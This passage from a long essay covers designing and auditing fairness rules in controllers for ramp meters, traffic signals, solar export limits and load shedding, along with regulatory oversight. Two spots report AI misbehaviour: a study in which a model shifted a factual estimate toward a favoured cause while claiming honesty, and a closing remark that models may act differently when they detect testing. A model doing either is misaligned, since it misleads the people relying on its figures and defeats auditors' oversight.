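| Total delay (vehicle-hours) | 3,591 | 2,230 | 1,479 |
| Average delay at the worst ramp (seconds) | 550 | 330 | 259 |
| Average delay at ramp J (seconds) | 67 | 48 | 67 |
| Vehicles that set off | 44,994 | 44,812 | 40,798 |

Drivers at ten of the eleven ramps with enough traffic to compare had shorter delays than under ALINEA. Only drivers at ramp J had longer delays, and theirs were about the same as they would have been without meters. Total delay fell by a third. If this held up on a real road, the change would be very worthwhile, since the new term needs only communication between ramps and a software update.

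But about 4,000 fewer vehicles set off than under ALINEA, a drop of 9 percent. Riehl and colleagues call the number of vehicles robust and don't explain where the others went. They may have been waiting outside the simulated roads, where their delay wouldn't count. An average uncounted wait of about 11 minutes per missing vehicle would cancel the reported saving of 751 vehicle-hours. The controller also doesn't account for how many cars fit on a ramp, and a real queue could spill back into city streets. The losers might then be residents and drivers who never meant to use the freeway.

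### When "equity" means a larger total

In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train software, by trial and error, to run traffic signals along a corridor. They penalized the software according to how many people it delayed, counting pedestrians, people in cars and passengers on public transport. In seven simulated scenarios from Melbourne, it delayed significantly fewer people than other learning systems and standard controllers did.

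This corrects the bias of counting vehicles instead of people. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 44 earlier studies and found only two in which the software's objective included anyone outside a vehicle or treated travellers as individuals.

The result is still a total, so full buses and busy crossings are likely to gain, and a lone driver on a quiet side street is likely to lose. Measured in people delayed, this kind of fairness doesn't reduce the total benefit, by definition. A city that adopted this controller because the paper's title includes the word "equity" might not expect some residents to wait longer than before.

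### A trial on real roads

All of these results come from simulations. The Esslingen study fixed its traffic in advance, so drivers could not start using a side street as a shortcut when it became faster. Each team also chose its own measure of fairness, whether equality between buses, the longest delay at a ramp or the number of people held up. A method that does well on one measure may do badly on another, so the studies can't be ranked.

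Riehl and colleagues call for field trials of their ramp controller, and traffic signals would be just as easy to test. Minnesota's shutdown of its ramp meters in 2000 compared metering with no metering. A better test would compare two controllers on the same roads. A city could switch between its existing signal program and a fairer one in two-week blocks, in random order, so that neither ran during all the school holidays or bad weather.

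In the Esslingen simulations, average delay varied by about 20 seconds from run to run, and the reported improvement was 13 seconds. If delay varied as much between real weekdays, testing each controller for about 40 weekdays would be enough to tell an improvement of that size from chance. Real traffic probably varies more, and drivers need time to change their routes, so six months would be safer.

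Before starting the trial, the city should publish what it will measure, including total delay per person, the average and longest waits on each approach, and traffic on nearby streets. Detectors have to reach past the end of the longest queue, or the trial will repeat the problem of the missing vehicles in Amsterdam. Someone other than the controller's designers should analyse the data. If the longest waits fell clearly and total delay rose by no more than a percent or two, the city would have little reason to return to the old program.

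A utility can test rules for solar curtailment, which some streets need on many sunny afternoons. It could assign two rules at random to similar streets for a summer, then compare the total energy lost and the losses of the homes at the end of each line. It can't stage a blackout to test rules for power cuts, but it could record every switch and every overloaded line in real shortages, then calculate how much less power it could have supplied with a fairer list of feeders.

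## Writing the chosen values into a controller

A council that has settled on a rule still has to get it into the software. Hall and colleagues set out a four-step procedure:

1. List the possible plans and work out what each person or place would lose under each one.
2. Decide which comparisons between those losses the evidence supports, which narrows the choice of aggregation rule.
3. Set the rule's weights and, if it needs one, the reference point from which it measures gains.
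4. Find the best plan, and publish the rule and its settings with the reasons for them.

The published reason can be short. An operator that cuts solar output might say that it weights everyone's losses equally when adding them up because all the homes have identical panels and pay the same tariff. A resident with different panels could then show that the reason is false in her case.

The procedure leaves out several decisions. It starts from a fixed list of people, so a dam operator can't use it to decide whether to count farmers downstream. It has no step for setting guarantees such as a minimum supply, or for deciding whether engineers, regulators or residents should make the choices. Hall and colleagues discuss how to treat losses that build up over time, but none of the four steps covers that decision. A fuller procedure would begin by establishing who counts and who decides, and would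 add any hard limits before publication.

### Finding a stand-in for welfare

Engineers can't observe welfare directly, so they use a measurable stand-in, such as hours without power. The stand-in is good enough if it ranks plans in the same order as people's real losses would. Maximizing total welfare requires measuring gains on a common scale, so it needs a better stand-in than the Nash rule does.

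An operator using the Nash rule can measure each home's gain by its solar exports, without knowing what the home earns per kilowatt-hour. It has to count gains from zero exports. Below that point, a home is using its own power, and the value of that power depends on habits the operator can't see.

A poor stand-in for a chosen value can harm the people it was meant to help. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes software that helps distribute health services to 200 million Americans a year. It predicted patients' future costs instead of their needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the software recommended too few of them for extra help. A utility could make the same mistake by estimating need from past electricity use, since a family that can't afford heating uses very little.

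### Objective, weight, constraint or priority

In the two-district example, guaranteeing Far at least 15 units changes the split with the largest total from 40 and 10 to 30 and 15. An engineer can write the guarantee as the constraint *f* ≥ 15. The constraint's shadow price is 1, because each further unit guaranteed to Far lowers the total by one. The council should see this shadow price before it votes on the guarantee.

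The engineer could also protect Far with a welfare weight or a strict priority order. Some of these methods give the same result on an ordinary evening but different results when conditions change. The table shows Near's supply first:

| How the software treats Far | 60 units of capacity | Only 25 units of capacity | 60 units, but Far uses 4 per unit delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40, 10 | 25, 0 | 40, 5 |
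| Weight of 3 on every unit | 0, 30 | 0, 12.5 | 40, 5 |
| Weight of 3 on the first 15 units | 30, 15 | 0, 12.5 | 40, 5 |
| Constraint of at least 15 units | 30, 15 | No permitted plan | 0, 15 |
| First 15 units before anything else | 30, 15 | 0, 12.5 | 0, 15 |

With only 25 units of capacity, the software cannot meet the constraint and has no plan unless someone has written a fallback. A priority order avoids this problem by giving Far as much of its 15 units as possible. If Far's line deteriorates, the priority order and the constraint both protect Far even if Near gets nothing, whereas the weight stops protecting Far once doing so takes too much from Near. A weight is therefore suitable when the power is for comfort, but a priority order is more suitable when it runs ventilators.

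Constraints also give the software no reason to do more than the minimum, as Laufer and colleagues point out. If capacity rose from 60 units to 70, Near would get 40 units instead of 30, and Far would still get 15. Laufer and colleagues compare a city where private companies might maximize profit while meeting a contractual minimum of service to poor neighbourhoods with one where a public agency might maximize access within a budget. Both arrangements consider money and access, but they could give poor neighbourhoods very different levels of service.

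Putting a value in the objective can also go wrong. For example, a car designed only for safety would never leave its parking space. It is usually better to put things people want more of in the objective and protect things they can't do without through a constraint or a priority order.

### Fair each day or fair over a season

A controller that makes decisions repeatedly under uncertainty has to combine losses across time, possible outcomes and people. If it adds losses across time and people and averages them over possible outcomes, the order of these steps doesn't matter, but under maximin the order can change which plan is best.

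Hall and colleagues show this with a task that two people have to share twice. The same numbers work for power cuts on two evenings. Each evening, the operator can put the whole cut on one district, which then loses 10, or split it, in which case both lose 8. A smaller figure in the table is better:

| Plan | Worst expected loss, evening by evening | Worst actual loss, evening by evening | Worst expected loss over both evenings | Worst actual loss over both evenings |
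|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cut both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Near first, then Far | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each evening | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss a coin for who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The first two columns add the largest district loss on the first evening to the largest on the second. The last two add up each district's losses over both evenings, then take the largest total. If the operator tosses a coin each evening, each district can expect to lose 10 in total. But half the time the same district loses twice, for a total of 20, so the worst-off district's actual loss averages 15.

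An operator that insists on equal results every evening will split the cut both times, and each district will lose 16. If the districts took turns, each would lose only 10. Judging by expected losses has a different drawback, because deciding by coin toss would satisfy the rule even if the same district lost both tosses and bore all the losses. Actual losses over a season are therefore usually the best standard, as long as good service later can make up for bad service now. Later service can't make up for a stopped ventilator, so protection against that has to apply every time.

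### Spare buses for a city and a suburb

Hall and colleagues tested the four standards in a simulation of a transit operator with 13 buses. Six normally serve the city, three serve the suburb, and four are spare. Demand in the suburb is fixed, while demand in the city switches at random between moderate and high. After each day, a bus that ran in the city has a 2 percent chance of needing a day's maintenance, and a bus that ran in the suburb has a 1 percent chance.

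A round trip takes an hour, so the average wait is 5 minutes in the city and 10 in the suburb. Two spares for each zone would cut the waits to 3.75 and 6 minutes. In the model, a zone's gain is the minutes saved per traveller multiplied by the number of travellers.

Maximizing the total gain sent more spares to the city, where more people were waiting. Maximin narrowed the gap between the zones in different ways, depending on the standard:

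- **Actual gains each day:** On busy days in the city, the suburb got more buses so that its gain could keep up. Both zones ended the week with smaller gains than under the other standards.
- **Expected gains, daily or weekly:** The city got more buses on its busy days, and the suburb got more on the others. This came close to equality in a typical week but left a large gap when every day was busy.
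- **Actual gains over the week:** The operator kept track of what each zone had gained and compensated whichever was behind. This greatly reduced the gap in both kinds of week.

To meet the last standard, the controller needs to keep only a running total for each zone. Somebody still has to decide how far back that total should go, since few people would want a bus timetable to make up for something that happened ten years ago.

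The choice of measure also affects which zone counts as worst off. In this case, it is the zone that gains least from the spares, even if its passengers already had the shorter wait. An operator who cared most about the longest wait would have to measure waiting time itself.

Promises to compensate people later can fail when a controller keeps changing its plan. Many controllers plan several hours ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. In a simulation of households with batteries, Hall and colleagues found that a maximin plan gave one household no grid power at first and made up for it later. They warn that if the controller carries out only the first step of each plan, the household might never get its power. In a related test, where they reduced the capacity of one line, maximin put a larger burden on the worst-hit household over the whole run than minimizing total cost did,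 and total cost was 13 percent higher. A running total could help too, because each new plan would start from what the household was already owed.

### Fair export limits for home solar

Some networks limit how much power each customer may export and update the limits as conditions change. Moring, Farrell and Mathieu, in *Fair-Over-Time Distributed Energy Resource Coordination*, simulated such limits on a network with 56 connection points, each with its own generator. Three of their rules combined two aims, keeping cuts small and raising the smallest export limit:

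| Rule | Smallest total limit at any connection point | Total for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 276.0 |
| Fair at each moment | 1.44 | 254.2 |
| Fair over the whole period | 2.53 | 253.3 |
| Extra weight for past cuts | 2.03 | 235.7 |

Requiring fairness at each moment reduced the total by about 8 percent. Switching to fairness over the whole period then raised the smallest allowance by three quarters and lowered the total by less than half a percent. When Moring and colleagues tripled the size of the generators, the same switch more than doubled the smallest allowance and slightly raised the total. But the simulation assumed perfect forecasts, and a real operator can't be sure that tomorrow will be sunny enough to make up for a customer's cuts today.

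The rule that gave extra weight to past cuts made the limits more equal but wasted power. It reduced total output by about 14 percent even when the generators were so small that the network could take all their power. This is probably because a customer with no recent cuts has a weight of zero, so almost nothing in the formula discourages the controller from cutting that customer's output. An engineer could prevent this by giving every customer a small minimum weight.

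*Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (Quessongo, Gebbran and Unsihuay-Vila, 2026) separates safety from fairness. Its software first calculates the largest export limits the network can handle, then shares out the capacity more evenly while capping the extra energy this may waste. On a 33-bus network over one day, the energy lost to curtailment rose from 2.09 to 5.77 megawatt-hours, but no customer lost more than 11.31 percent of what they could have generated.

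That is a lot of energy to lose, though sharing may not account for all of it, because the method can also leave some export capacity unused on purpose. The cap is still a good idea because it lets a regulator decide in advance how much energy to give up for fairness. The follow-up, *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty* (2026), acknowledges that the earlier results don't show how often forecast errors would push the network past its limits.

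### Controllers that learn from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the objective. Engineers write a formula that scores each step, and the software learns to maximize the total score. Any mistake in the formula therefore carries over into the controller's values.

Standard methods maximize the expected sum of the rewards from each step. If the transit operator's engineers set each day's reward equal to the smaller of the two zones' gains, they have chosen, perhaps without realising it, equality every day, which left both zones worse off over the week. To reward equality over the week instead, they would have to give the software each zone's running total and base the reward on the final totals.

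A reward based on an average can also hide a badly served district. A controller that supplies 99 percent of demand in 19 districts and 50 percent in the twentieth averages 96.55 percent, so it scores higher than one that supplies 96 percent everywhere. More training would only make the software better at finding plans like the first controller's. Engineers can give the worst result more weight in the reward or report each district's results separately, and they should probably do both.

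The guarantees are limited. If engineers know the probability of every event, they can calculate the best policy under any of the four standards for maximin without any learning. Hall and colleagues describe reliable learning methods for these objectives as an open problem, especially on large networks. For controllers that plan ahead, one theorem guarantees that the average social loss will eventually be no worse than under the best unchanging plan. The theorem requires each plan to end at the state that this unchanging plan maintains, and it applies to rules for judging each moment separately, not to rules for compensating people over time. It limits only the combined loss, so it doesn't guarantee any particular district good service.

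Hard limits therefore shouldn't depend on what the software has learned. A separate program can check each proposed action and block any that would overload a line or switch off a protected feeder. It can enforce only limits that it can calculate from the available data.

### Can a language model apply a written rule?

A utility could instead give a language model written instructions, such as "keep the total high but don't neglect remote districts", and let it decide each case. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the model would not make these trade-offs consistently.

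Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models hand out tasks to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. Giving tasks to the best performers produced more correct answers for the cost but shared the tasks less equally. Most of the 20 models favoured efficiency, but all were less efficient than a simple rule that chose from the smaller models with the best record. All 20 also shared the tasks less equally than random assignment did.

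Changing the instructions also changed the balance. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised the score by 0.08 on average. These models are no longer the latest, and the recipients were other programs, so we can't tell from these results how a current model would treat two districts.

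Wording is still a problem with newer models. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge their share of an imaginary treasure and compared their answers with those of 150 people. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, agreed with people 61 percent of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4 at 67 percent. In the written reasoning of three models, including Phi-4, the standard of fairness depended mostly on whether they were asked if their share was acceptable or if they wanted to swap.

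Similar effects appear in other decisions. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a choice between individual and group interests. The models picked a given option 4.3 percent of the time in one version and 68.8 percent in the other. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing the same odds as gains or losses changed the advice of all seven models tested. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money would make up for a user's inconvenience. Asking in a language other than English usually raised the amount, sometimes about a hundredfold. Such figures would be unsuitable as welfare weights for a utility in a bilingual city.

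A precise rule would leave less room for interpretation, but the model might still have to estimate need or harm. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a donation would go to a good cause only if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 kept revising its estimate, from 54 million to 36 million, until it fell below the 40 million threshold, while repeatedly stating that it was being honest. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases were small and that they did not test high-stakes decisions. Still, a model that preferred to spare one district could overestimate the harm there, and so favour that district even while applying the official rule correctly.

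For now, a language model is better suited to helping people write and explain a rule than to applying it during a shortage. It could turn a council's wishes into a formula and show what the formula would have done in past shortages. Once the council approved the formula, ordinary optimization software could apply it the same way every time.

### Do formulas hide the choices?

Laufer and colleagues' main criticism applies even to software that follows its formula perfectly. They argue that optimization looks objective but depends on earlier choices about what to maximize, which options to consider and whose interests to include. People then treat the label "optimal" as a justification, even though an engineer can make almost any decision optimal by choosing a suitable objective and ruling out enough alternatives.

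The two-district example shows this. The split of 30 and 15 has the largest product. It also has the largest total if Far must get at least 15, or if Far's first 15 units have a weight of 3. An official who had already chosen 30 and 15 could pick whichever justification sounded best, and nobody could tell from that evening's result.

Hall and colleagues' approach suggests the reply that engineers already make these choices, often by following industry habits, and that a published rule at least lets other people challenge them. The official's three justifications also lead to different results when capacity falls or a line deteriorates, so once the official publishes one, people can see on the next unusual evening whether the operator is following it.

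This reply works for choices that appear in the formula, but not for options that the engineers never included. In the example of a city with 100 feeders, a formula could share power cuts perfectly among the 40 available feeders, yet someone reading it wouldn't learn that the other 60 were exempt or that smaller circuits would have let most of those 60 share the cuts. Laufer and colleagues call for better documentation of how people use optimization. For a public network, that documentation should include who approved the rule, which people and options it leaves out, and what the software does when it can't meet every limit.

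## Checking what a controller actually values

Even when a utility documents its rule in full, residents have to trust that the software follows it. An outside auditor can check whether the operator kept to the rule, what happened to each place, and how much weight the decisions gave to each place's gains. These checks can give different results. Suppose a utility promises to deliver as much power as it can, and supplies 40 units to one district, Near, and 10 to another, Far. It has kept its promise, but Near gets all the power it wants and Far gets only a quarter of what it wants. The split isn't evidence of bias, because an operator that valued a unit equally in both districts would have chosen it too.

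| Question | Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator follow its rule? | Run the software again on the recorded inputs | Saved inputs, settings, software version and staff overrides |
| What happened to each place? | Compare losses by area over several years | Metered supply for each feeder or street |
| What weights do the decisions imply? | Work back from choices to values | The options open at the time, and an estimate of how much each place gains |

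### Running a decision again

In a *replay*, the auditor feeds the recorded inputs back into the software and compares the result with what the operator did. Suppose the rule is to maximize the total while guaranteeing Far 15 units, or its full demand if that is lower. With 60 units of capacity, the software should deliver 30 to Near and 15 to Far. If the meters show 34 and 13, either someone overrode the software or it used inputs different from the recorded ones.

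A replay alone can't reveal bad inputs. Suppose a faulty forecast put Far's demand at 13 units instead of 40. The software would correctly deliver 34 and 13, and a replay would produce the same result. The auditor would find the mistake only by comparing the forecast with other evidence of Far's demand, such as meter readings from ordinary evenings.

Ordinary optimization software produces the same plan from the same inputs unless several plans tie. If they do, the auditor should compare the plans' scores rather than the plans themselves. Software that learns from experience is harder to replay because it may have changed since the shortage, so the operator needs to keep a copy of every version it uses. If the rule compensates places for past cuts, the operator also has to save the running totals of those cuts as they stood on the evening of the shortage.

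These checks don't help much with decisions that people make under pressure. A replay of Entergy's feeder tool would have covered only about the first 75 megawatts of the May 2025 power cuts in New Orleans, because staff chose the rest breaker by breaker.

### Counting losses by area

Whether a pattern of losses is suspicious depends on the rule for allocating cuts. Suppose there are 40 feeders and 12 shortages, and 10 feeders lose power in each shortage. If the feeders take strict turns, each should lose power exactly three times, so even one feeder with five cuts shows that something went wrong.

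If the utility draws lots each time, the average is still three cuts per feeder, but some feeders will lose power more often. The chance that a particular feeder loses power eight or more times is about 0.3 percent, but with 40 feeders, the chance that at least one does is about one in ten. A reporter who looks for the worst-hit street and finds eight cuts in 12 shortages therefore has only weak evidence against the utility. Nine cuts would be much stronger evidence, since the chance that at least one feeder has that many is under 2 percent.

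An auditor can avoid this mistake by choosing which areas to compare before looking at the data, or by checking whether the worst-hit feeder also does badly in later shortages. Even a gap that chance can't explain may come from the layout of the circuits, as the Texas blackouts showed, so it doesn't reveal how much weight the operator gave each place.

### What a Mexican poverty program implied

An operator may favour a group because that group gains more, or because the operator gives that group's gains more weight. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) presents a way to tell these apart and tests it on PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997. PROGRESA paid poor families about $20 a month on average if they kept up school attendance and doctor visits. Within poor communities, officials ranked households by a poverty score.

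Suppose the program would raise one household's consumption by 10 percent and another's by 8 percent, and officials rank the two households equally. If nothing else affects the ranking, they must value each percentage point of extra consumption for the first household 0.8 times as much as for the second.

To do this for thousands of households, the researchers first had to estimate how much each one would gain. They could do so because the program had started in 320 villages chosen at random, while another 186 waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared 6,642 households with children across these villages, using a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that estimates how the effect of a program varies between different kinds of people. They then looked for the values that made the actual ranking most likely if officials had ranked households, with some random error, by

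*μᵢ* × (Δ*cᵢ* + *λ*₁Δ*sᵢ* + *λ*₂Δ*hᵢ* + *C*).

Here *μᵢ* is the household's welfare weight, which can vary with income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of its head. Δ*cᵢ* is the gain in the logarithm of consumption per person. Δ*sᵢ* and Δ*hᵢ* are the changes in missed school days and children's sick days, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are how much those count compared with consumption. *C* is the value of enrolling a household regardless of the program's effect on it.

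Officials ranked indigenous households 47 percent higher than otherwise similar ones. But indigenous households also gained so much more consumption that the ranking implicitly gave them 11.7 percent less weight, with a likely range of roughly 4 to 19 percent based on the standard error. If every household had counted equally, indigenous households would have ranked about 4.2 times as high as similar ones, instead of 1.47 times. A new poverty score the government adopted in 2003 implied no clear difference in weight.

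This doesn't show that officials cared less about indigenous families. They may not have known who would gain most when they designed the score, and any mistake about that would show up as a difference in weight. The method also assumes that outcomes missing from the formula have no value. For example, an auditor who left out children's health could misread concern about sick children as favouritism towards large families.

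Some of the estimates were too rough to use, even with data from 6,642 households. The best estimate for sickness had the wrong sign, which would mean that officials wanted children to be ill more often.

An auditor of power cuts would find it harder to get suitable data. The method can estimate gains only if who receives the service varies at random, including among people the rule would normally pass over. A utility that chooses feeders for brief outages by lottery creates some of that variation. The auditor could then compare spoiled food or indoor temperatures on feeders that lost power and feeders that kept it. But the lottery would leave out feeders that serve hospitals, and nobody should black out homes at random for three days to measure the harm.

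A later paper, *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, 2024), shows how to infer a planner's whole aggregation rule from the planner's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. The possible rules include maximising the total, the Nash rule and maximin, so the method in effect estimates how strongly the planner objects to inequality. The paper proves that the number of judgements needed stays manageable even when some are mistaken. However, it assumes each person's gain is known, and estimating gains was the hard part in Mexico.

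Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that equal weights are also a value judgement. Training a model for the best average accuracy already assumes a welfare function in which every correct prediction counts the same. A utility that trains its model this way could forecast demand well in a large district and poorly in a small one. Far's faulty forecast of 13 units could arise this way.

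### One split, several possible weights

An auditor can also work back from the split in the two-district example to the objectives that could explain it. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) review the general technique in *Inverse Optimization*. It starts from a decision and finds every objective under which that decision would have been the best one available.

Let Near's weight be 1 and Far's be *w*. Suppose first that benefits are linear, so each extra unit does as much good as the last. A split is then the best available if the auditor can find shadow prices for the binding limits that add up to each district's weight. Let *p* be the shadow price of capacity and *q* the shadow price of Near's 40-unit demand limit. Neither can be negative, and a limit that isn't binding has a shadow price of zero.

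At 30 and 15, only capacity is binding. A unit delivered uses 1 unit of capacity in Near and 2 in Far, so

1 = *p* and *w* = 2*p*.

The auditor infers that *w* is exactly 2. At 40 and 10, Near's demand limit is binding too, so

1 = *p* + *q* and *w* = 2*p*.

Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, *w* could be anything from 0 to 2. One evening at 40 and 10 therefore doesn't show whether the operator treats the districts equally or doesn't care about Far at all.

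If the utility has published its weights, the auditor can look for the smallest change to them that would explain the decision. Chan and colleagues describe this as the most common form of the problem. If the published weights are equal, they already explain a split of 40 and 10, but explaining a split of 30 and 15 would require doubling Far's weight. With real data, usually no single set of weights fits every decision, so the auditor looks for the set that fits best.

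Now suppose that benefits are logarithmic, so that a unit does less good the more a district already has. An extra unit is worth 1/*n* in Near and *w*/*f* in Far. If the operator settled on 30 and 15, it saw no advantage in trading two units in Near for one in Far, or the reverse. That means

*w*/15 = 2/30,

so *w* is 1. From the same split, one auditor would report that the operator favours Far by two to one, and another that it treats the districts equally.

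When the split is 40 to Near and 10 to Far, the operator might have given Near even more if Near could have used it. The auditor can therefore conclude only that *w*/10 is no more than 2/40, so Far's weight is at most half of Near's. This split now looks like a bias against Far, although it looked consistent with equal weights under linear benefits.

For the alpha-fair family of curves, the general formula is *w* = 2(*f*/*n*)*^α*, which gives an upper limit instead of an exact value at 40 and 10:

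| Assumed benefit curve | Far's weight at 40, 10 | Far's weight at 30, 15 | Far's weight at 20, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (*α* = 0) | At most 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Square root (*α* = 0.5) | At most 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Logarithm (*α* = 1) | At most 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| More sharply curved (*α* = 2) | At most 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |

The weight inferred from how a controller splits a resource between two districts depends on the assumed benefit curve, so it means very little unless the audit specifies the curve used. The only exception is an equal split, which gives the same weight under every curve because both districts are at the same point on it.

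The same applies to the Mexican result. Björkegren and colleagues used logarithms, so a 10 percent rise in consumption counted the same for a poor household as for a better-off one. If an indigenous household consumed 20 percent less than an otherwise similar household, its weight per percentage point would be 0.883 of the other household's, but its weight per peso would be about 10 percent higher (0.883/0.8 ≈ 1.10). Björkegren and colleagues point out that if an analyst wrongly assumes benefits are linear, the estimated weights will also reflect the curvature of the benefits.

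More evenings can narrow the possibilities. Suppose Far's line deteriorates, so that each unit delivered there uses 3 units of capacity. Three operators that might all have chosen 30 and 15 before would now do different things:

| Operator's objective | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a weight of 2 on Far | 40 | 6.7 |
| Logarithmic, with equal weights | 30 | 10 |
| Linear, with equal weights and a guarantee of 15 for Far | 15 | 15 |

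After observing enough varied evenings, the auditor could tell which formula the software was following. But a logarithm in that formula could mean either that people benefit less from each extra unit of power or that the operator gives priority to whoever has less. To tell which, the auditor needs evidence about how people live with and without power, which switching records can't provide.

### Who could do the checking?

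Most regulators are far from doing this kind of audit. New York's utility commission opened its inquiry on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must list their uses of AI and disclose their policies for managing it. The commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for AI governance (Utility Dive, 2026). Utilities must also report twice a year and say what kind of model they use (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The first filings were due within 60 days, around mid-November.

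An inventory is a sensible start, since nobody can audit software they don't know about. But it won't let an outsider replay a decision or see which districts lost power. It could also miss the most relevant software. The commission's definition of an AI system, read literally, covers an ordinary program that ranks feeders, but a utility could easily leave such a program out because it uses no machine learning.

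Connecticut may take a more useful approach by asking utilities to report each AI system's objectives and level of human oversight. The state's attorney general and consumer counsel requested this in October 2026, when they petitioned its utility regulator for a similar review, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. A regulator that knows a controller's objective can at least work out which places the controller will tend to underserve.

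Wholesale electricity markets already have something closer to a full audit. Each regional market in the United States has an independent monitor, such as Potomac Economics, with access to confidential offers and dispatch records. Monitors publish regular reports on the market's performance and refer suspected violations to regulators. Some routine checks are a form of replay. If a New York power station asks for much more than its estimated costs, the market software can recalculate prices using a cost-based offer instead, to see how much the high offer changed them.

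Regulators could ask market monitors to replay every episode of load shedding and check whether some districts lose power too often. The monitors currently look for sellers who push up prices, but they have the skills and many of the records for this work. They would also need data from local utilities, because the feeders that serve homes lie outside the wholesale market.

They would also need protection from the organisations they monitor. In 2007 the head of market monitoring at PJM, which runs the largest US electricity market, told federal regulators that managers had interfered with his work. A settlement then moved his team into a separate company.

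### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Some of these rules would help an auditor. A high-risk system must log events automatically, and the organisation using it must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Six months of logs is enough to reconstruct a recent blackout, but much too little to show whether the same places lose out each time.

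Article 27 of the AI Act requires many public bodies and providers of public services to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, including which groups it is likely to affect and how it might harm them. These are the most important questions when software decides who gets less power, water or road space. But the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page shows that the article exempts systems in "point 2 of Annex III", which the law firm Freshfields confirms is the critical infrastructure category. A utility or road authority therefore doesn't have to carry out the assessment for these systems. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on AI, makes the same exception.

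Some controllers that share out capacity may not count as high-risk. The amended Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Emergency load-shedding software seems to fit. However, the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as parts the system can function without, such as water pressure monitors. A program that times every traffic signal in a city is hard to describe that way. If it falls outside the category, the logging duty doesn't apply to it.

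None of the high-risk duties for infrastructure applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. They will now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Systems already on the market by then will largely be exempt until their design changes significantly, and networks often keep their control software for many years.

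The exemption from the rights assessment is hard to defend for software that chooses which neighbourhood loses power. Security is a poor reason to skip the assessment, though it may be a good reason to keep parts of it confidential. National regulators could require a similar assessment through utility licences without waiting for a change in EU law.

### Missing records, secrecy and staged tests

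Poor record-keeping would make many audits impossible. Oncor, for example, had no ZIP code breakdown of its 2021 power cuts. A utility could automatically save the inputs to every decision and send its regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each file the same day. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the file's contents, but it would let the regulator detect any later changes. This costs very little, and I can't think of a good reason for a utility to refuse.

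*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities* (Slate, Parisot and colleagues, 2024) lists explainability, privacy and cybersecurity among the industry's challenges, and in an audit they conflict. A full list of exempt feeders would help explain a utility's decisions, but it would also show an attacker which lines serve hospitals and military bases. A vetted auditor could examine the whole list in private, then publish the hours of power each district lost and the share of its load that was exempt.

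Household data needs similar care, because meter readings can show when a home is empty and a medical priority list shows who depends on a ventilator. Auditors often protect people by publishing only averages for large groups, but these can hide a small group that does badly, as the tract averages in the Texas wildfire simulation showed. It would be better to do the calculations household by household in a secure setting and release only the results. The July amendment may help with bias audits in Europe, since Orrick notes that it extends the legal basis for some uses of personal data to detect bias.

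If a utility ever lets a general-purpose AI model make these decisions, the model may behave differently in a replay than in a real shortage, because some models can tell when they are being tested. An auditor should therefore give more weight to what the model did in real shortages than to what it does in replays.
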